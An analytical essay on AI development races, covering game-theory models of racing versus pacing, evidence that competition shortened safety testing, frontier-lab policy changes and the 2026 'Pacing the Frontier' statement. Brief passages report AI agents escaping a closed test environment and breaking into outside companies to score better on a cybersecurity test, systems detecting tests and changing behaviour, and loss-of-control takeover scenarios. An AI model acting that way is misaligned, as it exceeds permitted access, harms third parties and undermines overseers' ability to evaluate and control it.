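*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analyses how 338 people behaved in a continuing race, which they played online in pairs, each in the role of a company. In every round, a player chose safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. The player who got furthest won a large prize but could lose everything. The risk of this grew with their share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

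Players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their rival had done so. When a player was level in the race and had just played safe, a rival's unsafe move multiplied the odds of an unsafe reply by about 1.8. Falling behind also tended to push players toward unsafe choices. Players' general appetite for risk did not predict their choices, and they were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent.

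People therefore seem to answer a rival's recklessness with their own, which the threat behind pacing depends on. This habit can also start a race that neither player wanted. The evidence is weak, though, because Fernández Domingos and Han had planned to test the effects of risk level and risk appetite, found neither effect, and noticed the other patterns afterwards. In addition, a setback in their game harmed only the player who had taken the risk.

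### How far to trust the assumptions

The models all assume that developers must give up some capability to gain safety. In the 2013 race model, a team loses one unit of performance for every unit of safety it adds. In practice, some safety work makes products better. Training on human feedback, for example, made language models better behaved and far more useful, and business customers will pay for reliability. But a company that holds back a finished system for testing does lose time, and the race models describe that choice fairly well.

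Fudenberg and Koh assume instead that safety advances at its own speed whatever the firms do. This assumption could be wrong in either direction. If researchers need the newest models to make progress on safety, slowing the frontier will slow safety too. Lowering *g* from 0.5 to 0.2 raises the cutoffs in the example from 0.10 and 0.25 to 0.16 and 0.40, so pacing can be sustained only if the technology is more dangerous. If firms that slow down move staff and computing power to safety research, *g* rises and pacing gets easier.

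Most of the models also assume that a disaster hits everyone. That is reasonable for loss of control over a superintelligent AI, but not for smaller accidents. An AI system that helps criminals shut down hospitals might barely affect its developer's sales. Suppose the hazard to society is 0.3, but only one disaster in four would ruin the firms. The hazard to the firms is then 0.075, and the example moves from the region where only pacing lasts to the region where only racing lasts. Making companies pay for the harm they cause would move it back. Stafford and colleagues checked a version in which a disaster hurts only the state responsible, and their main results held. That state has a stronger reason to be careful, but the prospect of losing can still push it to gamble.

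At the other extreme, someone might think a rival's victory worse than a disaster. That would be an enmity above 1, which Armstrong and colleagues left out. Vice President Vance's warning about Americans "enslaved" to Chinese AI suggests an enmity not far below 1.

The least realistic assumption seems to be that every player has a single set of goals and knows the odds. A company contains executives, investors and engineers who want different things, and a country contains several companies. Fudenberg and Koh also model only two firms, while the United States has three leaders and China has dozens of developers. Most importantly, nobody knows the hazard, and two firms in the same race may estimate it very differently, one at 0.05 and the other at 0.30. The optimistic firm will race and set the pace for both. Because the danger depends on whoever is furthest ahead, the worried firm would lose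 profits by slowing down without lowering the risk.

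## What competition has done to safety at AI companies

If competition lowers safety standards, we would expect AI companies to test less when rivals are close and to be unwilling to hold back alone. There is evidence of both. But companies have also withheld models they could have sold, which we would not expect in a simple race to the bottom.

Firms in most industries have reasons to make safe products even when they compete. Customers stop buying things that fail, courts award damages, and regulators can take a product off the market. Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that these pressures may be too weak in AI, because customers cannot easily judge how safe a model is, regulators know less about it than its developer does, and much of the harm could fall on people who never bought it. Each company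 might then cut corners because it doubts that the others will be careful, even if it would prefer that they all were.

### Shorter tests and late reports

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, and one said that some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. Some testers of o3, a far more capable model, had less than a week. People who knew about the process blamed competition. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. That is plausible for routine tests, but greater efficiency would not help much with abilities that people find only after weeks of trying.

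Safety reports were also late that year. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety report on the model about three weeks later, explaining that the release had been experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4 in July and took more than a month to publish a report. All three companies had signed commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024 to be open about how they handled severe risks. The companies may still have run the tests, but without reports outsiders could not check them when the public began using the models.

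Anthropic, which presents itself as the cautious company, was under the same pressure. According to Bloomberg Businessweek, senior members of its safety team warned Amodei in mid-February 2025 that its next model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, might help someone make bioweapons unless it had the right safeguards. The model was days from release, and Anthropic was hurrying to keep up with its rivals. Anthropic released it on February 24, having concluded that it did not yet need the company's stricter safeguards. The company first applied those safeguards in May, to a different model.

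### Safety policies with rivals in mind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which severe risks the company tests for and the safeguards those risks require. In April 2025 OpenAI added that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had really changed and to announce any adjustment publicly. It also promised not to meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

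OpenAI has a point, because its safeguards prevent less harm once a similar system is available without them. (Anthropic had put a comparable provision in its policy in 2024.) But if every company had such a clause, a single reckless release would allow all the others to lower their safeguards almost to that company's level.

Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped a commitment to stop training more powerful models if their abilities outran its safeguards. The commitment dated from the first version, in 2023, though Anthropic could always revise the policy. Anthropic argued that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards: "The developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it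 thinks the whole industry should do. It allows a delay if Anthropic believes both that it leads the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

Anthropic had promised to stop even if its rivals did not, then withdrew the promise and cited those rivals. This is probably the clearest evidence for the race-to-the-bottom argument, although competition was not the only reason Anthropic gave. It also said that tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a danger line, and that no company could meet the highest security standards without government help.

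### Models that companies held back

Two months later Anthropic did hold back a model on its own, giving Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders. Regulation can't explain this decision, because news of what Mythos could do was what prompted the Trump administration to act as a gatekeeper for new models, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Fear of lawsuits and losing business customers may explain part of it, since a public release could have led to hacks of banks and hospitals that investigators would have traced to Anthropic. The restricted release was also good publicity. But Anthropic gave up months of sales in a close race, and a company that cared only about keeping up would probably have sold the model.

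Government orders, rather than voluntary restraint, explain the restrictions of that summer. In June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models (Goldstein, 2026, *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*). To comply, Anthropic suspended both models entirely for several weeks (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers after officials found that the model had similar abilities.

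By November Anthropic had made restricted access part of its business. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Anyone can buy Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations working in those fields can apply for Mythos. A company that sells its model in two forms loses much less by being careful than one that has to withhold it altogether.

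Moonshot's restraint is more surprising, because the company is Chinese and gives its weights away, so American courts have less power over it. When it released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, The Next Web reported that Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The previous model had scored 33 percent, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement. It probably lost few customers, since most want a model for writing software, not for hacking. It also had reason to fear governments, because a wave of attacks using Kimi would have strengthened the case for restricting open-weight models.

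Competition seems to have done the most damage to the parts of safety work that customers rarely notice, such as testing time, reports and promises about the future. Companies have been more careful where an accident would be public and traceable to them.

### The turn towards pacing

A company that is afraid to slow down alone can ask for a rule that binds everyone. On June 4, 2026, Anthropic published a report on AI systems that build their own successors. Anthropic wrote, as Goldstein quotes it, that a meaningful slowdown would require several leading labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with each able to verify that the others had stopped. It called the incentive to cheat "enormous", since whoever continued in secret could take the lead. Amodei made a milder proposal that month in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He asked for mandatory outside testing of the most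 powerful models and a government power to block their release, much as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft.

On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into at least two outside companies while trying to score better on a cybersecurity test. Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. The company's disclosure, which Nolan quotes, describes the narrower step of deactivating the unreleased prototype involved and restricting researchers' access to it.

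A week later, on July 28, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to back an international effort to create "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they wanted the option of slowing down later, with a third party's support. The employees gave the same reason that Askell, Brundage and Hadfield had given seven years earlier, writing that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally.

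*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) counted 1,134 signatories on the first day, 267 of them anonymous. By August 2 there were 1,324, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). They included Amodei and several other founders of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and its chief research officer Mark Chen. Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's head of safety and alignment, Anca Dragan, also signed. The blogger thezvi noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed the statement as companies. Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape its wording, so employees who signed were hardly defying their managers.

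The Trump administration was unwilling to slow down. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on September 8 that a pause was impossible "because the Chinese won't pause" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). The same month, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives".

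In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons to slow down. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was doing more of the work of building AI. Second, the July incident made him worry that within six to twelve months, a more capable group of agents, just as badly aligned, could take over the entire internet. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Now, he argued, an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

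His plan had three steps:

- Outside evaluators would work inside each company, with access like an employee's, and would check that it kept its safety commitments. Amodei compared them with the supervisors that some regulators place inside banks. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
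- Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Altman called the evaluators a "great idea" and said that OpenAI would admit them too, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). OpenAI also said it would not go public that year while its safety efforts continued. Musk and Hassabis agreed with Amodei's general argument. President Trump did not, and The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reported that he blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the dangers.

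On September 29 Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on superintelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the terms as voluntary internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the message to the companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Amodei later welcomed the accord because it encouraged other companies to admit evaluators, but the accord did not commit anyone to slowing down.

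### Who has slowed down

Anthropic has slowed down a little. On November 30 Amodei announced that the company would start training its next generation of models in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. Anthropic wanted time to protect the new model's weights and improve its alignment, not to respond to an accident, and it would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that the company had also stopped general releases of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse. More than 100 technical staff were moving to safety and security work, joining dozens who had already moved.

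Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait between finishing training on a model that advances the frontier and using that model for research on improving later ones. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days. If a company finishes such a model every four months, 14 days is about an eighth of the cycle, while 60 to 90 days is between half and three quarters. Anthropic is therefore doing by itself at most a quarter of what it would accept if its rivals had to do the same, which is how a company would behave in a trust dilemma.

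A six-week delay is not trivial when the leading American companies are, in Amodei's words, "rarely more than a few months apart". But Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 between his two essays, and the delay had only just begun. Investors did not seem to mind. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement.

Anthropic has delayed one generation of models, but there is little sign that other companies have followed, and the industry as a whole has not slowed. The day before Anthropic's announcement, Google DeepMind credited the latest jump in Gemini's abilities to self-improvement, the process that Amodei wants to limit. OpenAI's pause in July came after an accident, and in early September the company said it had built an "automated research intern".

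### Why not stop alone?

ABC News points out that the leading companies could slow down whenever they liked. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that the industry should be allowed to police itself. He notes that when Anthropic called for a slowdown, it was winning the race, preparing to go public and telling investors about a possible $30 trillion market.

The usual reply is that a company that stopped alone would lose its place to a less careful one without making anybody safer. In October Epoch AI gave the best models of Anthropic and OpenAI the same score, so the frontier would have been just as advanced if either company had withdrawn. This is a good argument against a long pause by one company but a poor one against a delay of some weeks, which Anthropic now evidently thinks it can manage. It also doesn't excuse publishing a safety report three weeks late.

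Amodei's other reason for staying in the race is that a leading company can make careful practices attractive to others, which he calls the "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that when a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such conversations, he writes, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have the same effect. OpenAI's quick promise to admit evaluators fits this account, but promising access is much easier than giving up speed. Amodei also concedes that a leading company speeds up the whole field, even when it sets a good example.

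### Protecting the leaders

Another objection is that pacing would protect the companies already in front. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, says that slowing the frontier "functions like a moat", and Fudenberg and Koh cite other critics who warn that government intervention could mostly protect the leaders' profits. Four days before "Pacing the Frontier" appeared, a group of companies published a letter, organised by Microsoft, defending open-weight models. Its 235 signatories included Nvidia, Amazon and, later, OpenAI. They argued that relying on a few closed models weakens competition and creates single points of failure. Anthropic did not sign. It replied that it had never asked for a ban on open-weight models, but called for a crackdown on large-scale distillation, which helps smaller rivals catch up.

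A speed limit at the frontier would be an odd way to protect a leader, though, because its followers could keep catching up while it waited. The objection is stronger against the rules that would come with a limit. Audits and resident evaluators may cost a small developer nearly as much as a large one, and a crackdown on distillation would hurt followers directly. Amodei's June proposal would require testing only for models above a computing-power threshold. That would spare most small companies, but not a well-funded newcomer trying to reach the frontier.

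### Agreements between competitors

American law makes it risky for companies to slow down together. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts usually rule against agreements between competitors to limit what they produce. A pact among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to develop models more slowly could look like such an agreement, since customers would wait longer for better products.

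Safety is a weak defence in antitrust law for rivals that agree to limit competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers whose code barred members from competing on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work, but the Court refused to accept that competition itself was the harm. Courts have good reason to be suspicious of such agreements, because rivals can also agree to be less safe. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to delay equipment that reduced pollution, and the carmakers settled.

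Without such a pact, companies can still petition the government together, as the July statement did, and the courts protect this. They can usually share safety research, and each can slow down by itself and say so. Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support". Both can be right, since agreeing on a testing standard is much less likely to break the law than agreeing to limit the pace of development.

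States do not have this problem, because no antitrust authority can forbid a treaty. In other respects, companies should find cooperation easier than states do. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield list five things that help rivals cooperate: trust that the others will cooperate, a large gain if everyone does, a small loss for whoever cooperates alone, a small gain for whoever cheats, and a bad outcome if nobody cooperates. In the two-by-two games, trust is the probability *p* and the other four are each player's payoffs.

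A company that holds back alone may lose customers or go bankrupt, while a state that does so may fear conquest, so a company loses less if its trust is misplaced. Companies also have more reason to trust each other, because engineers move between them and would probably notice cheating. Most importantly, American companies have a government above them that can inspect them all and fine any that cheat, which changes the payoffs in a way that a promise cannot. But that government cannot fine Chinese companies such as Moonshot or Zhipu, and any rule that applies only to American companies will be harder to keep as the Chinese companies catch up.

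## Whether a state gains by racing to superintelligence

A company that falls behind in AI may lose its customers, but a state might lose its independence, so governments have a stronger reason to race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for an American race in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay of June 2024. (The legal and security site Lawfare reported that he was also raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on the same thesis.) Most of the case is in the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, and it has five premises:

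- Superintelligence is near.
- The first state to build it will gain a decisive strategic advantage.
- The rival will not stop.
- A lead buys time for safety.
- A rival's victory would be worse than the added risk of racing.

Mateusz, a researcher at Convergence Analysis, pointed out in 2025 that the argument also depends on racing still being the best choice after other countries react to it. The winner of a race can end up worse off than if nobody had raced.

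### The argument for an American race

Aschenbrenner expected AGI by about 2027. He thought an intelligence explosion would then produce superintelligence about a year later, according to the *Summary of Situational Awareness*.

Aschenbrenner's example of a decisive lead is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, yet an American-led coalition destroyed it in a ground war of 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 soldiers and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 soldiers and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner credits a lead of 20 to 30 years in technologies such as guided bombs, sensors and stealth. He argues that superintelligence could squeeze a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could be as decisive. He thinks such a lead could even defeat nuclear deterrence, because better sensors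 would find submarines, tiny drones would sabotage missile launchers, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.

He doubts that a treaty could prevent a race. The nuclear treaties of the 1980s left both superpowers with thousands of warheads, so a side that secretly built more would have gained little. But if a few months' lead in superintelligence is decisive, a side that cheated could gain everything. Two governments that fully understood the danger of losing control would also understand this, so neither would trust the other to hold back.

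However, a large lead would let the United States be careful. Aschenbrenner suggests that it might have to stop for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion to make sure its AI was safe, which it could do with a two-year lead but not with a two-month one. Once it was clearly winning, it would offer China a deal in which China accepted safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous technology, and the United States shared the benefits of superintelligence and promised not to interfere in China's affairs.

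Others have since defended parts of this plan. In an October 2024 essay, Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and then share the benefits of AI with countries that supported the coalition. He now calls for pacing. Rendall and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg, who in August 2026 called for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

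### How large a lead would have to be

The premise that superintelligence is near looks stronger than it did in 2024, because AI now does a growing share of AI research. But a short timeline alone is not a reason to race, because it also leaves less time to make superintelligence safe.

It is much less clear whether a lead would be decisive. If AI compressed a century of progress into ten years, America's current lead of three to eight months would equal roughly three to seven years of ordinary military progress. That would be a useful advantage, but much smaller than the 20 to 30-year lead that Aschenbrenner credits for the victory over Iraq.

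In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI advancing through numbered levels. A state at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. They doubt that any state could open such a wide gap. A follower can copy the leader's methods or steal its models, and most American AI companies rate about two or three on a five-point security scale, where five means withstanding the best-equipped foreign governments. Military strength also depends on large numbers of weapons, which factories have to build however clever the design. Even nuclear deterrence might survive. The political scientist James Fearon, cited by Rendall and colleagues, thinks superintelligence would struggle to overcome some countermeasures.

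Mateusz adds that much greater power does not always let a country impose its will without unacceptable losses, as the United States found in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq. Aschenbrenner's example of a decisive victory is the coalition's destruction of Iraq's army in 1991, but after 2003 the United States failed to establish the government it wanted there. Defenders of racing can fairly answer that the United States would only need to be safe from China, not to govern it.

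Supporters of racing have a stronger argument that even a short lead could matter. In a fast intelligence explosion, a few months could separate roughly human-level AI from AI far beyond it, and the leading state might use the more advanced systems to hack and shut down a rival's forces before it had manufactured any drones. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that an intelligence explosion could produce a large gap. But a state has a decisive advantage only if it controls its AI, and control is hardest when each system quickly builds a more capable one.

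Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that racing states face a dilemma. If progress is gradual, rivals can see the danger coming and will either keep up or interfere. If progress is sudden, one state may get far ahead, but there will be little time to improve the methods for controlling its AI. The argument suggests that the largest leads would come with the greatest danger of losing control, though it does not rule out that a state could win decisively and keep control of its AI.

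### What the winner would face

Katzke and Futerman grant that superintelligence would be decisive and that governments understand this. They argue that a state that raced on these assumptions would have to avoid three dangers: war, loss of control over the AI, and a concentration of power at home.

The danger of war comes from the rival's reasoning. If American leaders believe that superintelligence could disarm China, Chinese leaders can believe it too, and they would have reason to attack American data centres before the project was finished. They might use cyberattacks or conventional missiles and hope that the United States would limit its response. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for an American project to avoid this risk:

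- China does not understand what superintelligence could do. But then it is not racing, and the United States has no need to.
- China does not know how far the project has got. This is unlikely, because such a project needs enormous data centres and power supplies.
- China thinks it can win. But then the race is so close that the United States has no lead to spend on safety.

The United States would lose its lead if Chinese spies stole the American model. Good security could prevent the theft, but if it did, China would have more reason to attack.

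Rendall and colleagues are less sure that a rival would attack. Officials who have never seen a superintelligent AI may dismiss it as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over its data centres. But the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and officials might change their minds if they saw an intelligence explosion under way. Aschenbrenner also expects the incentives to strike first to be "tremendous", at least initially. He hopes a large American lead would persuade China to accept a deal, but Katzke and Futerman fear it would persuade China to attack.

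Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is. They argue that it becomes both more likely and more harmful if superintelligence can defeat a superpower's armed forces, because those forces could not stop a superintelligence that escaped control. Rendall and colleagues cite a survey in which 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043. They also note that current systems can often detect tests and sometimes change their behavior in response.

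The last danger is political. Aschenbrenner warns that a dictator with superintelligence could rule forever, because AI police and soldiers would never disobey. Katzke and Futerman reply that the same machines would give whoever controlled an American project power over other Americans. Builders could design an AI to refuse illegal orders, as a human soldier can, but designing it well would take public debate, which is difficult in a secret project working at full speed. Aschenbrenner hopes the American constitution would hold. The United States does have more checks on its leaders than China does, but those checks would be weakest during a race.

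This argument is limited because it assumes that governments are rational and well informed. A government that only half understood superintelligence would be less likely to attack a rival's data centres, but also less careful with its own AI. Katzke and Futerman therefore have a good answer to Aschenbrenner, who expects both governments to recognise what is at stake. Their argument is weaker for a race between governments that mostly want economic growth and prestige.

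### Spending the lead on safety

Under Aschenbrenner's plan, the United States would use its lead to slow down when the danger is greatest. That lead is currently small, and a six-month pause would use up most or all of it if China kept going at full speed and did not depend on American progress.

The United States can increase its lead without developing AI faster, by stopping companies from leaking their methods, guarding model weights and limiting China's access to chips. Aschenbrenner calls urgently for the first two and praises the early limits on chips. Better security would help a government that wanted to slow down as much as one that wanted to race, so this part of his programme doesn't depend on the rest.

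Speed itself makes AI development riskier. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suppose that racing doubles the pace of development. Researchers then have half as long to study and use each generation of AI, so they will probably have done less safety work by the time AI reaches any given level of ability. A racing state would also find tests for dangerous abilities less useful, because a test showing that a model is too dangerous to develop further helps only if somebody is willing to stop.

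Defenders of racing reply that safety research needs powerful AI, because results from weak models may not apply to stronger ones and stronger models can do some of the research themselves. This argument has some merit, but it is a better case for having advanced models to study than for replacing them as quickly as possible. The argument also addresses only misaligned AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list four other catastrophic dangers: deliberate misuse, preventive war, a breakdown of society after repeated disruptions, and a gradual handover of power to AI that works as intended. Preventing these would take laws, institutions and diplomacy, which faster AI development doesn't speed up much.

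A government would also have to want to use its lead to make superintelligence safe. Rendall and colleagues object that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned. A race could give the United States the time it needs for safety work and still end in disaster because its leaders used that time to get further ahead.

### Whether the rival will race anyway

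Many supporters of racing think American restraint would be pointless because China will race whatever the United States does. The evidence suggests that China is not yet set on reaching superintelligence first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no stand on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race. They deny that such certainty is realistic, and argue that one country's racing makes the other more likely to race too.

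Even if China were racing, that would not prove that racing was in China's interest or America's. Katja Grace, who argued in *Time* in 2023 that AI is not an arms race, illustrates this point in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026). She imagines several cities, each hurrying to pull a wooden horse through its own gates before its enemies get theirs. Each horse may contain treasure or enemy soldiers, and a city can't learn which is in its own by watching others pull theirs in.

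Her image shows why going fast might not benefit even a selfish state, but it leaves out part of Aschenbrenner's worry. A city cannot ignore an enemy's horse if it contains a weapon that can destroy every other city. Persuading the enemy to leave its horse outside, or stopping it from bringing the horse in, might be better than pulling in a second one. If neither is possible, the city has to decide whether defeat or the soldiers in its own horse would be worse.

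### Which disaster is worse

The physicist Arthur Compton, who led the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, said of the risk that an atomic test would burn up the atmosphere that it was "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk the end of humanity. The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" expressed the opposite view, and a government that holds that view will accept a large risk to avoid defeat.

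In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks it has a 90 percent chance of controlling it. It also thinks there is a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States holds back, and it regards Chinese domination as no better than human extinction. The United States decides to build because the risk of the worst outcome is 10 percent if it builds and 20 percent if it holds back.

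Small changes to the example can reverse the decision. If the project also had a 15 percent chance of setting off a ruinous war, the chance of avoiding both disasters would be 0.9 × 0.85, or 76.5 percent. Building would then carry a 23.5 percent risk of disaster, and holding back would be better. Even without any risk of war, holding back would also be better if an agreement cut the chance of a Chinese project to below 10 percent. In the original example, the two choices would be equally bad if the United States thought extinction twice as bad as Chinese domination and was sure that China could control its AI.

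Nobody can measure how much worse extinction is than subjugation. But a state that treats them as equally bad ignores everyone outside its borders, and probably many of its own citizens, who might prefer a bad government to death.

### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

The two sides disagree most sharply about what would happen to a state that raced while its rival held back. Aschenbrenner thinks it would gain a decisive advantage, which makes the race a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman think it would face a high risk of war, loss of control and despotism, so it would rather hold back as long as its rival did, which would make the race a trust dilemma.

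Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum move from one game to the other in three steps. The numbers are one state's payoffs.

| View of the race | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| A race is more dangerous than its supporters think | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Winning is also worth less | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation also brings benefits of its own | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

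The top two rows are prisoner's dilemmas. In the third row, a state that races still does at least as well as one that holds back, whatever its rival does. Only the bottom row is a trust dilemma, so the conclusion depends on cooperation bringing benefits of its own, such as joint safety research and common rules for testing. Someone who thinks the United States and China could never cooperate in this way would rely on the third row instead and favor racing.

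Calling the race a trust dilemma also doesn't establish how much trust restraint requires. Katzke and Futerman illustrate their trust dilemma with payoffs of 10 if both cooperate, 2 for defecting alone, 1 if both defect and 0 for cooperating alone. With these numbers, a state should cooperate if it sees at least a one in nine chance that its rival will. With the payoffs in the bottom row of the table above, the chance has to be at least one in three. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of their numbers matters, but a government cannot work out from the order alone how much it needs to trust its rival.

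### A model in which both can be right

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, built a model that can produce either dilemma. Two states each choose to race or to pause, and four quantities determine the result:

- The capability gap, Δ, is how far the leader is ahead.
- The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0, where a state does not mind if its rival wins safely, to 1, where the winner takes all.
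- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, *C*, falls on both states. A safe victory is worth 1, so a *C* of 2 means a loss twice that size.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, determines how easily the weaker state can win.

A state that pauses takes full precautions, and if it wins, its AI is safe. A state that races gains 0.15 in capability, but if it wins, there is a 15 percent chance of catastrophe. When both make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

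1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)).

Δ rises by 0.15 if only the leader races and falls by 0.15 if only the follower races. A state's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *W* if its rival wins safely, and −*C* if there is a catastrophe.

Take two equally capable states, with *W* = 1, σ = 0.1 and *C* = 2. A state that races alone wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1.5)), or 0.818. State A's expected payoffs are:

| A | B | A's expected payoff |
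|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Pauses | 0.5 × 1 = 0.50 |
| Races | Pauses | 0.818 × (0.85 − 0.15 × 2) = 0.45 |
| Races | Races | 0.5 × 0.85 − 0.15 × 2 = 0.125 |
| Pauses | Races | 0.182 × 1 − 0.818 × 0.15 × 2 = −0.06 |

This is a trust dilemma, but A should pause only if it is at least 79 percent sure that B will. If *C* is 5 instead of 2, A needs to be only 20 percent sure.

The model has four possible outcomes, which Roussel and colleagues call worlds:

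| World | What the states do | When it occurs in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Level states, *C* below 1.59 |
| Trust | Both pause or both race | Level states, *C* from 1.59 to 8.86 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Level states, *C* above 8.86 |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the follower races | For example, Δ = 0.2 and *C* = 2 |

Subversion may be the case most relevant to the United States and China. With a gap of 0.2, the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both paused. If the leader pauses while the follower races, its chance drops to 62 percent, but it still prefers to pause because racing would add to the danger. The follower races because it would otherwise very likely lose. Reassurance would not stop it from racing, but a larger share of the benefits might. The model can't show whether China is in this position, because nobody knows how many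 months a gap of 0.2 represents.

As in earlier models of AI races, restraint becomes easier if winning matters less or luck matters more. When the states are evenly matched, lowering *W* from 1 to 0.7 reduces the cost at which a mutual pause can last from 1.59 to 0.81. Raising σ from 0.1 to 0.2 instead reduces it to 0.76. Aschenbrenner would offer China a share of the benefits after an American victory. That share would lower *W*, so promising it before the race might do more good.

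### Where the 15 percent comes from

Roussel and colleagues chose 15 percent after looking at surveys of AI researchers. Typical estimates of the chance of human extinction were around 5 percent. In a survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of a disaster on that scale. In an older survey, the estimated chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome was 31 percent. Fifteen percent lies between these figures, but Roussel and colleagues did not calculate it from them.

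The surveys also covered advanced AI in general, while the model requires an estimate of the extra risk from haste. The model assumes that superintelligence is perfectly safe if its builder takes full precautions. Suppose careful development still had a 5 percent chance of catastrophe. In the worked example, a state would then get 0.375 if both paused and 0.43 if it raced alone, so the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma. The same happens if careful development is safe but racing has less than about a 13 percent chance of catastrophe. These changes matter less when *C* is large, and someone who thinks extinction is far worse than defeat should use a *C* well above 2.

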